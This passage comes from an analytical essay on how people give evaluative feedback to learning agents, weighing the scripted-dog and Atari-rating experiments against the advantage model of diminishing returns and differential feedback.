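The predicted signs now match the experiment in all three groups, but the order doesn't, because the dog that used to be good still gets the harshest response. Making the owner more confident that Fido will improve wouldn't fix this. The punishment for the steady dog would approach −4 but couldn't exceed it, and the praise for the improving dog would disappear on the way. The data don't refute the reply, since the difference between the steady and degrading groups may be chance. They don't support it either, because MacGlashan and colleagues did not measure what the trainers expected, so the baseline can be set wherever it fits the results.

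Annoyance at being ignored would better explain the order of the three groups. By the third episode, trainers in the steady group who disliked the detour had objected to it twice, with no effect. Trainers in the degrading group were seeing it for the first time. Trainers in the improving group had probably punished the walk through the green tiles, and the dog now seemed to have listened. If trainers react to whether the dog heeds their feedback, they would be harshest with the steady dog, milder with the degrading dog and pleased with the improving one, as they were in the experiment. Such feedback also depends on history, but it doesn't compare the dog's action with the value of its current policy.

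The trainers gave feedback after every step, so the steady group responded to the same move to the left in all three episodes. Their responses should have become harsher from one episode to the next if annoyance was building up, but should have been about as negative the first time if they simply thought the detour was wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues report only the third episode, so readers can't make this comparison.

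### A step that means little by itself

Another difficulty is that the definition of advantage assumes the agent returns to its usual policy after the action. If a dog normally walks through the green tiles, stepping left and then returning to that policy is no improvement, because the dog wastes a step and presumably still ends up in the green. Taken literally, the advantage model doesn't predict praise for the step left.

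Praise makes sense only if trainers took the step as the start of the alright route. They could recognize it because they had seen examples of all three behaviors before training. So the trainers who praised the improved dog were probably responding to a policy change they inferred from a single move. The argument for the advantage model in the earlier version of the paper avoids this problem by assuming that the agent behaves perfectly everywhere except at the one place where it makes its choice, but the scripted dog in the experiment went wrong along most of its route.

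The instructions also said that previous training had made the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Trainers normally have to estimate an agent's habits from its behavior alone, so these descriptions and the examples probably strengthened the effect of history.

The labels alone may have produced part of the effect. People may praise a dog they think of as bad for anything decent it does, out of kindness, and hold a dog they think of as good to a higher standard. To separate the label from the history, an experimenter could tell trainers that the dog is bad without showing its bad behavior, or show them the behavior without a label. The wording of the instructions also suggests a standard of quality. Two of the three groups punished a route that the researchers had called "alright".

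These results come from one step on one map. The pattern could differ in a task where performance varies continuously, or where the middling action is closer to the best one. The dog's behavior was also perfectly consistent within the first two episodes, unlike a real learner's.

The experiment also has no reported test of diminishing returns, which would require trainers to watch a dog adopt a good action and keep doing it. No dog took the good route in the third episode. The closest case is the degrading group, whose trainers watched a good dog in the first two episodes, but the paper doesn't report their feedback for those episodes. Two episodes would also leave little time for praise to fade.

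### A similar experiment with video games

No one appears to have published a direct replication. The closest work is *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which reports six randomized studies with 150 people in each, 900 in total, also recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants watched two videos of an agent playing an Atari game and rated each performance from 1 ("Terrible") to 5 ("Excellent").

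Each group watched two videos, and the second always showed a middling agent, one that scored 40% to 60% of what a state-of-the-art agent can reach. One group first saw a beginner that scored about 10%, and another first saw an expert. A control group saw a middling agent in both videos, and Ramesh and colleagues used its ratings of the first video as the baseline. MacGlashan and colleagues had no such ratings of the middling performance from people who had not yet seen any other. Participants received no labels for the agents and no instructions on how to rate them, and in most of the studies they could not see the game's score.

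The results were similar in Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout. People who had just watched a beginner rated the middling agent higher than the baseline group did, and people who had just watched an expert rated it lower. All six differences were significant. In each comparison, if we pick one person at random from the group that had watched a beginner or expert and one from the baseline group, their ratings differ in the expected direction 63% to 69% of the time, counting ties as half.

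Ramesh and colleagues repeated the Pong study with the score on display. This time, in 78% of comparisons, a person who had seen the beginner rated the middling agent higher than a person who had seen the expert did. That is close to the 75% for the improving and degrading groups in the dog experiment, although the tasks and scales are very different. Ratings after the expert were still lower than the baseline, but the difference was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.069).

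These results make it much less likely that the dog experiment was a fluke, or that its labels produced the whole effect. They also provide evidence, missing from the dog experiment, that people judge more harshly after good performance. They don't help with the steady group, because Ramesh and colleagues don't separately report the control participants' ratings of a second middling video, the equivalent of the steady dog's third episode. The results can't confirm the change of sign either, because a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent" has no point at which praise turns into punishment. Participants also rated a whole game rather than a single action.

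One result from Ramesh and colleagues counts against differential feedback. Using Pong, they varied how much training the agent in the second video had completed (40%, 60% or 80% of a full session). For people who had first watched a beginner, the improvement should have looked larger as the agent's training increased. But their tendency to rate the agent above the baseline fell from about 66% of random pairs to 62%, and then to 56% at most. At 80%, the three groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.24).

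Ramesh and colleagues suggest that by this point the agent was almost indistinguishable from the expert. That would explain why watching the expert made little difference, but not why watching the beginner made less difference than before. Perhaps the agent now looked so good that there was little room for higher ratings. They describe these findings as preliminary, and the comparison with the beginner group at 80% only just fell short of significance (p = 0.054), so I wouldn't put much weight on the absence of an effect. Still, there is no sign that ratings grow with the size of the improvement.

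The two papers differ mainly in how they interpret such results. MacGlashan and colleagues treat the effect of history as a sensible way to teach. Ramesh and colleagues treat it as a perceptual error, a contrast effect, in which the last thing a person saw pushes their judgment of the next thing in the opposite direction. They cite research that found such effects in Olympic gymnastics scores, essay grades and speed-dating ratings. A gymnastics judge isn't trying to teach anyone, and the previous gymnast's routine is no evidence of how the current one usually performs.

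A contrast effect fits the steady group better than the advantage model does. If trainers disliked the detour in itself, at around −18, their response would stay near that level over three viewings because they would have nothing to contrast it with. The detour would look better after two walks through the green tiles and worse after two perfect runs. But the degrading group, which saw the perfect runs first, gave the detour an average of −10.8, milder than −18. Unless that difference is due to chance, it counts against the contrast account as well as the advantage model.

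An experiment with two dogs could distinguish the advantage model from a contrast effect. Trainers would watch one dog walk through the green tiles twice and then see a different dog, whose habits they already know, take the detour. Under the advantage model, the first dog's behavior would not affect feedback on the second, because it gives no information about the second dog's policy. A contrast effect would raise that feedback anyway. Neither paper includes such a test.

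### What later papers made of it

In the abstract of their 2017 paper, MacGlashan and colleagues claim that the learner's current policy influences whether people give positive or negative feedback for a decision, and their evidence supports this. They also introduce COACH, a learning algorithm that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. However, their case for diminishing returns is an argument about a formula, and the experiment bears directly on only one of the three patterns that behavior analysts recommend, praise for suboptimal improvement.

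Later papers have blurred that distinction. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, credit the 2017 paper with "a set of user studies". They say these studies illustrate diminishing returns, for example, with the trainer becoming less and less likely to give redundant praise as the agent settles into correct behavior. But the 2017 paper reports one experiment with members of the public, and it did not measure whether praise for correct behavior fades. The experiment asked participants for a response after every step, so it could hardly have measured how often people choose to respond.

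The other trainer in the 2017 paper, a co-author, did use diminishing returns and differential feedback while teaching a wheeled robot to follow a ball and do other simple tasks. The robot sessions therefore show that a person who knows the technique can apply it, but not that people do so unprompted.

The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) is more cautious. It says that a trainer "may" richly reward a slightly better action and then stop rewarding it once the agent adopts it, and cites the 2017 paper for both claims. The improving group supports the first claim. The closest evidence for the second is the steady group, but its trainers punished a habitual action, which goes further than withholding praise, and we don't know whether they had ever praised it.

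*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), another survey, states that the three training strategies "coincide with how humans tend to provide feedback". The 2017 paper had introduced them as things trainers are taught to do. The claim changed from professional advice to a description of ordinary behavior without any new data.

The 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* correctly reports the central result, that the same action may receive different feedback at different levels of competence. It also says that trainers tend to reward improvement relative to the learner's current competence "rather than absolute performance". The dog experiment doesn't support that contrast. Two of its three groups punished a safe but slow route, one after seeing better behavior and the other after seeing that same route. One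 of the simpler explanations is that both groups applied an absolute standard.

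## Praise for a dog that masters its task

Two experiments by Ho and colleagues, also with a scripted dog, provide evidence on diminishing returns, which the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues does not. The first of the two also appears in their 2015 conference paper. Ho and colleagues mainly tested whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages about which actions are right, and concluded that people use them as messages. Because everyone in an experiment trained the same dog, which became perfect on a preset schedule, the results also show what happens to praise for a good action once it is routine.

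### Nine tiles and a slider

The map is a small version of Fido's garden:

| Path | Path | House |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Start | Garden | Garden |

The trainer must teach the dog to reach the house by going up, up, right and right, without stepping on the four garden tiles. The first three steps are intermediate actions, meaning correct steps on the way to the goal, and the fourth reaches the goal.

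After every step, the trainer set a slider with much the same labels as MacGlashan and colleagues' slider, but coded from −1 to +1. A mild but uncomfortable shock was −1, a scolding −0.5, doing nothing 0, "Good dog!" +0.5 and a few treats +1. The instructions asked people to treat settings equally far from the middle as equally good or bad. Trainers had to respond before they could continue, so these experiments also measure how strongly people praise, but not how often.

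Most people set the slider at or near one of its five labels. In the first experiment, 79% of responses fell within 0.05 of one. An average of 0.65 therefore probably mixes treats, kind words and some indifference, and few trainers would have chosen that exact value.

### Single steps by unfamiliar dogs

Experiment 1a removed history by showing each dog take only one step. Thirty-nine people on Mechanical Turk judged 24 dogs, each in its own color. They imagined placing each dog on a tile, watched it take its step and gave feedback. The 24 steps covered every possible move from every tile. Their order was random, except that no dog started where the previous one had stopped, so that the steps wouldn't look like one dog's continuous walk.

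Responses averaged −0.03 over all 24 steps, so people had no general leaning toward praise or punishment on this scale.

Ho and colleagues also added up the responses to six of the steps that form a loop: up, up and right along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Like the biscuits on the path, such a loop would trap a dog that only wanted rewards. This is central to their case that people don't design feedback as an incentive.

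The scale mixes physical rewards with words, and people might treat the two differently. In Experiment 1b, another 80 people judged the same steps, half with a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half with a purely verbal one (harsh scolding, scolding, praise, strong praise). Ho and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' responses. These dogs had no history either, so the result doesn't show whether people stop giving a trained dog biscuits sooner than they stop praising it.

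### Two perfect days, then seven

In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. Each day it set out from the start tile and walked until it reached the house or had taken six steps. Ho and colleagues gave the dog a set probability of making a wrong move on each day, generated its walks in advance and showed the same walks to everyone. The feedback had no effect, but the trainers didn't seem to notice, and all of them rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive. They also expected a bonus that depended on how well the dog would do on its own afterwards. (Everyone got the full bonus.)

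Experiment 2b followed the same plan with 41 new trainers and a much longer run of perfect days. The dog's chance of a wrong move was as follows:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9–11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2a | 100% | 100% | 45% | 10% | 10% | 0% | Loop | – | – | – |
| Experiment 2b | 100% | 100% | 55% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Loop | 55% |

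On the loop day, the dog walked the six-step loop from Experiment 1a. The loop begins with the three intermediate actions, so during those steps it looked like another perfect day. Praise for those steps therefore shows how people treat a dog that has mastered its task, before they see it enter the garden.

In Experiment 2a, praise for intermediate actions fell by 0.034 a day from day 3 to day 8 (standard error 0.009, p < 0.001), a total of only 0.17. On day 8, after two perfect days, praise was still 0.65, which is more than a "Good dog!" for each step.

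In Experiment 2b it fell by 0.047 a day from day 2 to day 12 (standard error 0.007, p < 0.001). The fitted line starts at 0.89, and ten days at that rate bring it to 0.42, close to the 0.43 that Ho and colleagues estimated separately for day 12. So praise roughly halved, but a dog that had walked the route perfectly seven days in a row still got nearly a "Good dog!" for each routine step. (The analysis includes correct steps from day 2, although a dog with a 100% chance of error shouldn't have taken any that day. The article doesn't explain this.)

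If praise had kept falling at the same rate, it would have reached zero in about nine more days, but the decline may not have been linear. Praise could have dropped quickly at first and then levelled off around 0.4, which would be a serious problem for the advantage model, or it could have kept falling towards zero. The published slopes don't distinguish these possibilities, and neither experiment ran long enough to show which was right.

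The steady dog in MacGlashan and colleagues' study got −18.3 on a scale of ±50 for its habitual detour, or about −0.37 on the scale used here. The perfect dog got +0.43 for its habitual route. The advantage model predicts a response close to zero for both, but people punished the mediocre habit and praised the good one. Although the tasks and instructions differ, the contrast suggests that people keep judging an action by how good it is even after they have come to expect it.

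In Experiment 2a, praise was also higher for intermediate actions closer to the house, by about 0.06 per step. The corresponding difference in Experiment 2b was smaller and not significant. The 2015 analysis of Experiment 2a included the step into the house and showed that the decline in praise differed between steps. The 2019 analysis covered only the three intermediate actions and showed no such difference. Praise for entering the house may therefore have changed differently over time from praise for the earlier steps, although the two analyses also used different statistical methods.

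Trainers varied widely around the average decline. In *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, a thesis on the same experiments, Ho correlated each trainer's daily total with the day, using the days of Experiment 2b when the dog performed perfectly. The correlation was significantly negative for only 17 of the 41 trainers, and only three of those 17 stopped rewarding the dog completely. But with seven days per person, a negative correlation has to be below about −0.75 to be significant, so some of the other 24 were probably cutting back too.

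### The same loop in three experiments

The six-step loop appears in all three experiments, which allows a rough comparison:

| Experiment | Dog's record before the loop | Average total for the loop | 95% confidence interval | Trainers with a positive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 | 36 of 39 |
| 2a | Two perfect days | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 | 24 of 37 |
| 2b | Seven perfect days | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 | 21 of 41 |

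The total shrinks as the dog's record improves, as diminishing returns would predict. But Ho and colleagues ran the experiments separately, with different people, and did not randomly assign anyone to a long or short history. The tasks also differed. In Experiment 1a, six different dogs took one step each, shown in shuffled order, while in the other two experiments one dog walked the whole loop in front of a trainer who expected a bonus. The trainers in Experiment 2b had also been training for longer than those in 2a.

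The totals of neighboring experiments are not clearly different either. Based on the published standard errors, the p-value is about 0.055 for the difference between Experiments 1a and 2a, and about 0.07 for the difference between 2a and 2b. Only the totals of the first and last experiments clearly differ, and those two experiments have the least in common.

The loop also tests the advantage model, because the total feedback the model predicts for it doesn't depend on the dog's habits. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the advantage of a step equals the points the dog earns on that step, plus the value of the tile where it lands, minus the value of the tile it left. Around a closed loop, every tile's value is added once and subtracted once, so only the points remain. This loop crosses two garden tiles and never reaches the house, so the dog loses points overall. A trainer who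 follows the advantage model should therefore give negative total feedback, whether the dog is a novice or an expert, provided the trainer's view of the dog doesn't change during the six steps. In Experiments 1a and 2a, most trainers gave a positive total. In Experiment 2b, the average is compatible with a slightly negative total, but half the trainers still gave a positive one.

A rough calculation separates praise from punishment in these totals. If each of the three intermediate actions earned about 0.65 in Experiment 2a, they contributed 1.95, so the other three steps must have contributed about −1.3. In Experiment 2b, the intermediate actions contributed about 1.3 and the other three steps about −1.1. Praise for the correct steps was a third lower, while net punishment for the rest of the loop was only about a seventh lower. Trainers may have lost interest in praising more than in correcting,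 but each total has a standard error of 0.19, so the difference between a third and a seventh could easily be chance.

### What the trainers noticed

For feedback to depend on the dog's policy, trainers have to notice how the dog is doing. After each day, they rated its ability, and from day 2 they also rated how much it had improved since the day before. Ho and colleagues compared these ratings with the probabilities in the script:

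| Experiment | Ability ratings and true ability | Improvement ratings and true improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 2b | 0.93 | 0.49 |

These are average correlations, calculated within each trainer. People tracked the dog's ability very closely and its improvement only loosely.

In 2015, Ho and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for improvement in Experiment 2a, much higher than the 0.44 in the 2019 article, which doesn't mention the change. The 2019 article averages the correlations with a different method, the Fisher transformation, which could explain why the figure for ability rose from 0.93 to 0.95. But that method tends to raise an average of positive correlations slightly, so it can't explain the drop for improvement. The later figure is better to use because it comes from the final analysis and is close to the result of Experiment 2b.

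A correlation of 0.44 may still understate how well the trainers judged improvement. The script set the dog's probability of error, but trainers saw only one short walk a day. A dog with a constant 10% chance of error can make no errors one day and several the next, and a trainer who reports that it got worse is describing the walks correctly. Ho and colleagues suggest that judging improvement takes more observations than judging ability. The figure for Experiment 2b is also uncertain because it covers only days 1 to 5, with four improvement ratings per person.

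Differential feedback is harder to give if people perceive improvement this poorly, but trainers could still react in proportion to the improvement they do perceive. Ho and colleagues could have checked this, because they recorded both ratings and feedback from the same people, but neither the papers nor the thesis reports whether trainers who saw more improvement gave more praise.

The ability ratings don't show that trainers knew the dog had mastered the task when they gave the leftover praise. The correlation shows only that the ratings rise and fall with the dog's actual ability. A trainer who rated the dog at 10% on its worst days and 60% on its perfect ones could have a correlation of nearly 1 and still have been far from sure the dog had learned the task.

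A trainer's doubt about whether the dog has learned the task could explain much of the praise it still receives. Suppose a trainer has seen the dog choose wrongly three times on a tile with two possible moves, and then correctly seven times. If the trainer starts with a count of one for each move, as Fido's cautious owner did, the estimated chance of a wrong move is four-fifths after the three mistakes and one-third after the seven successes. Under the advantage model, praise for the correct move falls in the same proportion, by 58%, if the stakes stay the same. In Experiment 2b, it fell by about 52%.

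That is surprisingly close, but this trainer gives a mistake on the first day as much weight as a success on the eleventh. The real trainers believed they were teaching the dog, so they had good reason to discount mistakes it made before they taught it. Their doubts and their praise should both have faded faster than this trainer's. The ability ratings for days 6 to 11 would show how sure the real trainers were, but the published correlations for Experiment 2b stop at day 5.

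### Other reasons to praise less

The decline is reliable, since it appeared with similar slopes in two separate groups of people and is very unlikely to be due to chance in either. Its cause is less clear, because the dog's mastery increased as the days passed. By day 12 of Experiment 2b, a trainer had watched the dog become perfect at the task, but had also moved a slider about 50 times for small pay.

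From day 5 to day 11, the dog performed perfectly, walking the same four steps every day. Ho found that total daily feedback still fell, with an average correlation of −0.44 between feedback and day. The dog's policy was no longer changing, so the cause must have been something in the trainer. The trainer's growing confidence in the dog would fit the advantage model, but boredom would produce the same decline, so these days don't separate the two explanations.

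One result makes tiredness a less convincing explanation for the decline in feedback. Sixteen of the trainers in Experiment 2b had at least some experience of training dogs, and their average correlation between day and feedback was −0.74. Among the 25 without experience it was −0.25, a modest decline about two standard errors from zero. There is no obvious reason for experienced trainers to tire so much faster, but they are more likely to have learned to gradually reduce rewards once a dog knows its task. Ho compared several background characteristics, but this difference is large enough (p < 0.001) to survive a correction for multiple comparisons. It suggests that part of the average decline reflects a learned technique.

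The bonus offers another explanation for the fading praise. Trainers knew the dog would soon have to do the task alone, so they had a practical reason to get it used to working without rewards. In 2015, Ho and colleagues suggested that some trainers were trying to "wean" the dog. Such trainers would give less praise because of the coming test, not necessarily because they thought the latest correct step deserved less. Trainers who expected to stay with the dog might have reduced their praise more slowly, or not at all.

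Trainers may also have switched from treats to praise. On this scale, replacing a treat with "Good dog!" halves the feedback from 1 to 0.5. If most trainers did that and a few stopped giving feedback altogether, the average would fall from around 0.9 to just over 0.4, which is close to what happened. Feedback would really have decreased, but it wouldn't necessarily have been heading towards zero, because trainers can go on praising a dog for years after they stop giving it treats.

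The experiment lacks a control group whose dog doesn't learn. That dog would keep walking into the garden throughout the same twelve days, but would occasionally take a correct step. If praise for those correct steps also fell by 0.047 a day, time alone would be enough to explain the decline. If praise held steady, the dog's mastery would be the more likely cause.

### The unreported relapse

Experiment 2b went on for one more day. On day 13, the dog's chance of a wrong move jumped to 55%, the same as on day 3. The same trainers saw an equally unreliable dog twice, once while it was improving and once after a long run of perfect days.

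This is close to the relapse test that would best distinguish the models. If trainers follow the advantage model, they should punish a step into the garden more harshly on day 13 than on day 3, and their praise for correct steps should recover.

No published analysis of these responses appears to exist. In the 2019 article, Ho and colleagues mention day 13 when they describe the method, but report no results for it. Ho refers to the relapse only in passing, remarking that without it more trainers might have stopped rewarding the dog. The papers also seem to have no public dataset, so outsiders can't do the analysis themselves.

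Some of the same researchers later ran studies with new tasks. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), people trained virtual dogs on a row of four tiles. The paper did not revisit the earlier data. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) is more relevant to the question of lost progress. Sarin and Cushman asked 243 people to guide a learner toward one target among 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape, color and pattern. People rated each of the learner's scripted choices from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (+2).

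The learner's first choice had nothing in common with the target. The second had the right shape, and the third had the right shape and color. The fourth choice also matched the target in two features, but which two depended on the group:

| Fourth choice | Average feedback |
|---|---|
| Kept the right shape, lost the color, gained the pattern | −0.27 |
| Kept the right color, lost the shape, gained the pattern | −0.93 |
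| Lost both, gained the pattern and tone | −1.32 |

All three choices matched the target on as many features as the one before, yet each drew negative feedback on average. The feedback was most negative when the learner gave up everything it had previously got right. Sarin and Cushman think teachers want to establish common ground first and build on it, and so object when a learner abandons something that seemed settled.

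The result looks like a penalty for regression, but a trainer with fixed values could produce the same order without considering the earlier choices. The features were the same for everyone, and an object with the right shape may look more like the target than one with the right tone. Comparing days 3 and 13 of the dog experiment could largely avoid this problem, because the dog walked on the same nine tiles both times and an analyst could match individual steps.

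## Feedback to agents that really learn

In the same 2019 article, Ho and colleagues report three more experiments in which feedback changed what the learner did next, whereas a scripted dog improves on schedule whatever its trainer does. A badly taught learner might never finish the task, and a learner might stop taking a step if the trainer stopped praising it.

Training an agent that learns probably felt much the same to the trainers as training a scripted one. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. It found that teachers judge whether a robot is learning by its behavior, and will adapt their teaching even to a scripted robot that learns nothing. If trainers praised learning agents differently from scripted ones, the most likely reason is that the learning agents behaved differently.

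Each of the three experiments had 180 trainers from Mechanical Turk, divided among six learning algorithms. The experiments used the nine-tile map from the scripted experiments, and trainers again expected a bonus based on how well the learner did on its own after training. Training lasted ten game days, each ending when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps. Trainers gave feedback with five buttons instead of the slider.

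- In Experiment 3a, the learner was a dog that took the step its algorithm rated best 80% of the time and a random other step 20% of the time.
- In Experiment 3b, the dog always took the step its algorithm rated best. Everything else was the same.
- In Experiment 3c, the learner was Alex, a four-year-old who plays in the mud and has to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor, not across the white carpet. He explored as much as the dog in 3a. The buttons ran from harsh scolding to high praise, with no shocks or treats.

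### Collecting biscuits or reading them

Four of the six algorithms maximize feedback. They treat a biscuit as a reward to accumulate and look for the behavior that yields the highest total over time. Two are "model-free", which means they build up habits tile by tile through trial and error. The other two are "model-based". They use a map and a record of the feedback for each step to plan the route with the highest total, so they react much faster when the feedback changes. Each kind has a neutral version and an optimistic version, which starts with high estimates for untried steps and so tries more of them.

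The remaining two algorithms use feedback as evidence of which action is correct. A rule specifies one move for each of the eight tiles outside the house, and a dog on this map could follow 2,592 such rules. Each algorithm starts with odds on each rule and revises them after every response. With the settings that Ho and colleagues used, a treat for going up from a tile multiplies the odds that "up" is correct there by about 7. "Good dog!" multiplies them by 2.7, and doing nothing leaves them unchanged. This amounts to assuming that the trainer follows the label model, with some noise. One version began with equal odds on all the rules, while the other considered only the 398 rules that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral in itself.

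Learners that read feedback as a sign were much more likely to master the whole task. The maximizers learned to stay on the path but often failed to go into the house, because walking part of the path again earned more praise than finishing. The two groups differed most on the last tile before the house. In an earlier live experiment with exploring dogs, reported in Ho's thesis, the sign-reading dogs were going from that tile into the house about 80% of the time by the end, the most possible for a dog that takes 20% of its steps at random. Model-free dogs did so about half the time, and it never became the dominant choice for model-based dogs.

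### How fast the praise faded

Praise for intermediate actions fell in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Learner | Starting level | Change per day | Standard error | Fall over nine days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | Exploring dog | 0.63 | −0.009 | 0.003 | 13% |
| 3b | Non-exploring dog | 0.61 | −0.027 | 0.003 | 40% |
| 3c | Exploring child | 0.71 | −0.010 | 0.003 | 13% |

The last column extends the daily change over the nine days from the first day to the tenth. Each decline is statistically clear, but it is small in the two experiments with exploring learners. At the end, trainers in those experiments were still giving more than a "Good dog!" (or, for Alex, more than mild praise) per correct step.

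Experiment 3c also weakens one explanation for the scripted results, that trainers switched from treats to praise as the dog improved. Alex's trainers could use only words from the start, and their praise still fell about as fast as in 3a. They could, however, move from high praise to mild praise.

In the scripted experiments, praise fell by 0.034 and 0.047 a day, faster than in any of the live ones. Part of the gap comes from different starting levels. Praise in the longer scripted experiment began at 0.89, so nine days at its rate would remove a little under half of it. The non-exploring live dog in 3b lost 40%, which is almost as fast proportionally. Only the two exploring learners differed much from the scripted dog.

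Feedback to the scripted dogs may have started higher because they were programmed to get everything wrong for two days, which made a correct step after that a large improvement. A live dog that hasn't learned anything yet takes the right first step about half the time, since the start tile has only two exits.

The live averages also include many learners that never mastered the task. In addition, a live trainer who cuts back on praise and sees the dog wander off might well go back to treats. Both model-based and model-free dogs gave the latest response a weight of nine-tenths, so a single "do nothing" could erase most of what a model-based dog had recorded for a step. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a similar problem in their robot sessions, where an agent trained with TAMER could unlearn a behavior once the trainer stopped praising it.

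A subtler cause is that live learners influence which steps the trainer judges. If a trainer stops rewarding a step, a feedback-maximizing dog tends to take it less often, so the data contain fewer low responses and a larger share of steps that still earn treats. This would make praise look steadier than the trainer's real inclinations, and it can't happen with a script that shows everyone the same steps. The statistical models allow each trainer a separate level and trend, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

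The buttons are a less likely cause, since most slider responses had been at or near the five labels anyway.

### Dogs that finished and dogs that walked in loops

Ho and colleagues found no significant difference between the six algorithms in how fast praise declined in any of the three experiments (in 3b, for example, p = 0.30). If trainers praise less as a learner becomes competent, we might expect praise to fade faster for learners that finished the task than for those that kept turning back.

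The analysis covers only the three intermediate actions, and the learners were alike in staying on the path, so this result is weaker evidence against the idea that feedback tracks the policy than it first appears. In 3a and 3c, the share of time spent on path tiles in the last four days did not differ detectably between algorithms. In 3b, the sign-reading dogs almost never left the path, and the others were on it most of the time, although the optimistic ones did worse than the neutral ones.

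Suppose a dog goes up, up and right, and then paces between the last two path tiles until the day ends. It takes all three intermediate actions every day, as an expert dog would, and its only mistake is on the tile next to the house. By the end, the advantage model therefore predicts almost no praise for either dog's first three steps. A trainer who follows the model would stop praising both dogs for walking up the path but would still object when the pacing dog turned back at the door.

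This reply is good but incomplete, because time on the path is an imperfect measure of routine. A dog that shuttles between the first two path tiles also spends all its time on the path, yet it never takes the third intermediate action. The right measure would be how often each learner chose the correct move on each tile. The differences reported at the last tile suggest that the earlier steps were fairly similar, but Ho and colleagues do not use this measure to test how quickly praise declined.

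The experiments could also have missed a noticeable difference in how fast praise faded for the two families of learner. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, assuming groups of equal size, suggests that each experiment would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.018 a day or more. That is twice the average decline in 3a and two-thirds of the average decline in 3b.

Trainers' tiredness also complicates the comparison. A dog that goes straight to the house needs four responses a day, while a dog that walks in loops needs ten. Praise should fall faster for the dogs that walk in loops if each response tires the trainer, but more slowly if trainers keep praising a dog that is still failing. Equal rates of decline therefore mean either that neither effect was large or that the two offset each other.

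Entering the house would be a better test than the intermediate actions because the learners differed in how often they did it. One dog went in every day and another perhaps once or twice in ten days. The advantage model predicts that praise for going in would fade for the first dog and stay high for the second. The trainers' responses to entering must be in the data, but the published tests of how praise changed do not include them.

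### The dog that never explored

Praise fell about three times as fast in 3b as in 3a. The difference between the two slopes is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Experiment 3c gave a similar result to 3a with a different story and labels, which makes exploration a more plausible cause than some peculiarity of 3a's participants.

The advantage model predicts this direction, because a dog that explores still goes wrong one time in five no matter how well it has learned the path, while a dog that never explores can become perfectly reliable.

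The size of the effect is harder for the model to match, because it predicts much larger drops than the observed 13% and 40%, even if the stakes stay the same. On the first step from the start tile, an untrained dog chooses correctly half the time, so the right move's advantage is 0.5 times the stakes (the difference in value between the right move and the wrong one). If the dog masters the step but keeps exploring, the advantage falls to 0.2 times the stakes, a drop of 60%. Without exploration, it falls to zero, a drop of 100%.

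Trainers may give a fixed amount of praise for any correct step, plus an amount that varies with the advantage. That would make both drops smaller, but the second would still be only 1.7 times the first. The observed ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.7 to 9, so this mixed model is only just compatible with the data. It might fit better if it accounted for trainers' doubts about whether the dog has really learned. When a dog explores, a trainer who mistakes its random steps for ignorance will underestimate how much it has learned.

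Steps closer to the house earned more praise in 3b, and praise for them fell faster in absolute terms (p < 0.05). If the steps are numbered from zero, as in 3a, the figure of −0.027 applies to the first step, and praise for the third fell by about 0.034 a day. But praise for both steps fell by about 40% over nine days. We'd expect this if each step has its own value to the trainer and some common factor gradually shrinks the response. That factor could be the dog's remaining chance of error, as in the advantage model, but it could equally be the trainer's enthusiasm.

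Tiredness doesn't easily explain the gap between 3a and 3b. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the average trainer responded to about 38 intermediate actions in 3a and 41 in 3b, too small a difference to triple the decline. Boredom is a better candidate, since a dog that does the same thing every day is duller to watch than one that occasionally steps into the flowers. A trainer who follows the label model but avoids unnecessary praise would also cut back more for a dog that never makes mistakes.

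Ho and colleagues did not test the difference between the two experiments or offer it as evidence of policy-dependent feedback. They removed exploration to see whether trainers would adapt once the dog's actions showed more directly what it had learned. Trainers were not randomly assigned to an exploring or a non-exploring dog, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison is still closer than most comparisons between experiments, because the recruitment, map, buttons and algorithms were the same. A single experiment that randomly assigned trainers to dogs with 0%, 10% or 20% exploration would test whether the effect is real. It could also include a dog that varies its route without making mistakes, to check whether boredom explains the effect.

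### The rewards that trainers didn't cut

Trainers had good reason to notice when a dog was walking in loops for treats, because their bonus supposedly depended on the dog reaching the house. They could also have fixed the problem by changing their feedback. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, an artificial teacher punished steps into the garden or backward along the path, and gave a large reward only for entering the house from the path. All six algorithms learned the task from this feedback.

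Real trainers did not move toward such a strategy. In 3a, they praised feedback-maximizing learners no less for intermediate actions than sign-reading ones (p = 0.86), and the overall amount of this praise did not differ in 3b (p = 0.36) or 3c. In 3a, trainers even praised model-based dogs slightly more than model-free dogs (an estimated 0.05, p < 0.01), although the model-based dogs were better at exploiting feedback. In 3b, they gave the feedback-maximizing learners relatively more praise for the later steps on the path.

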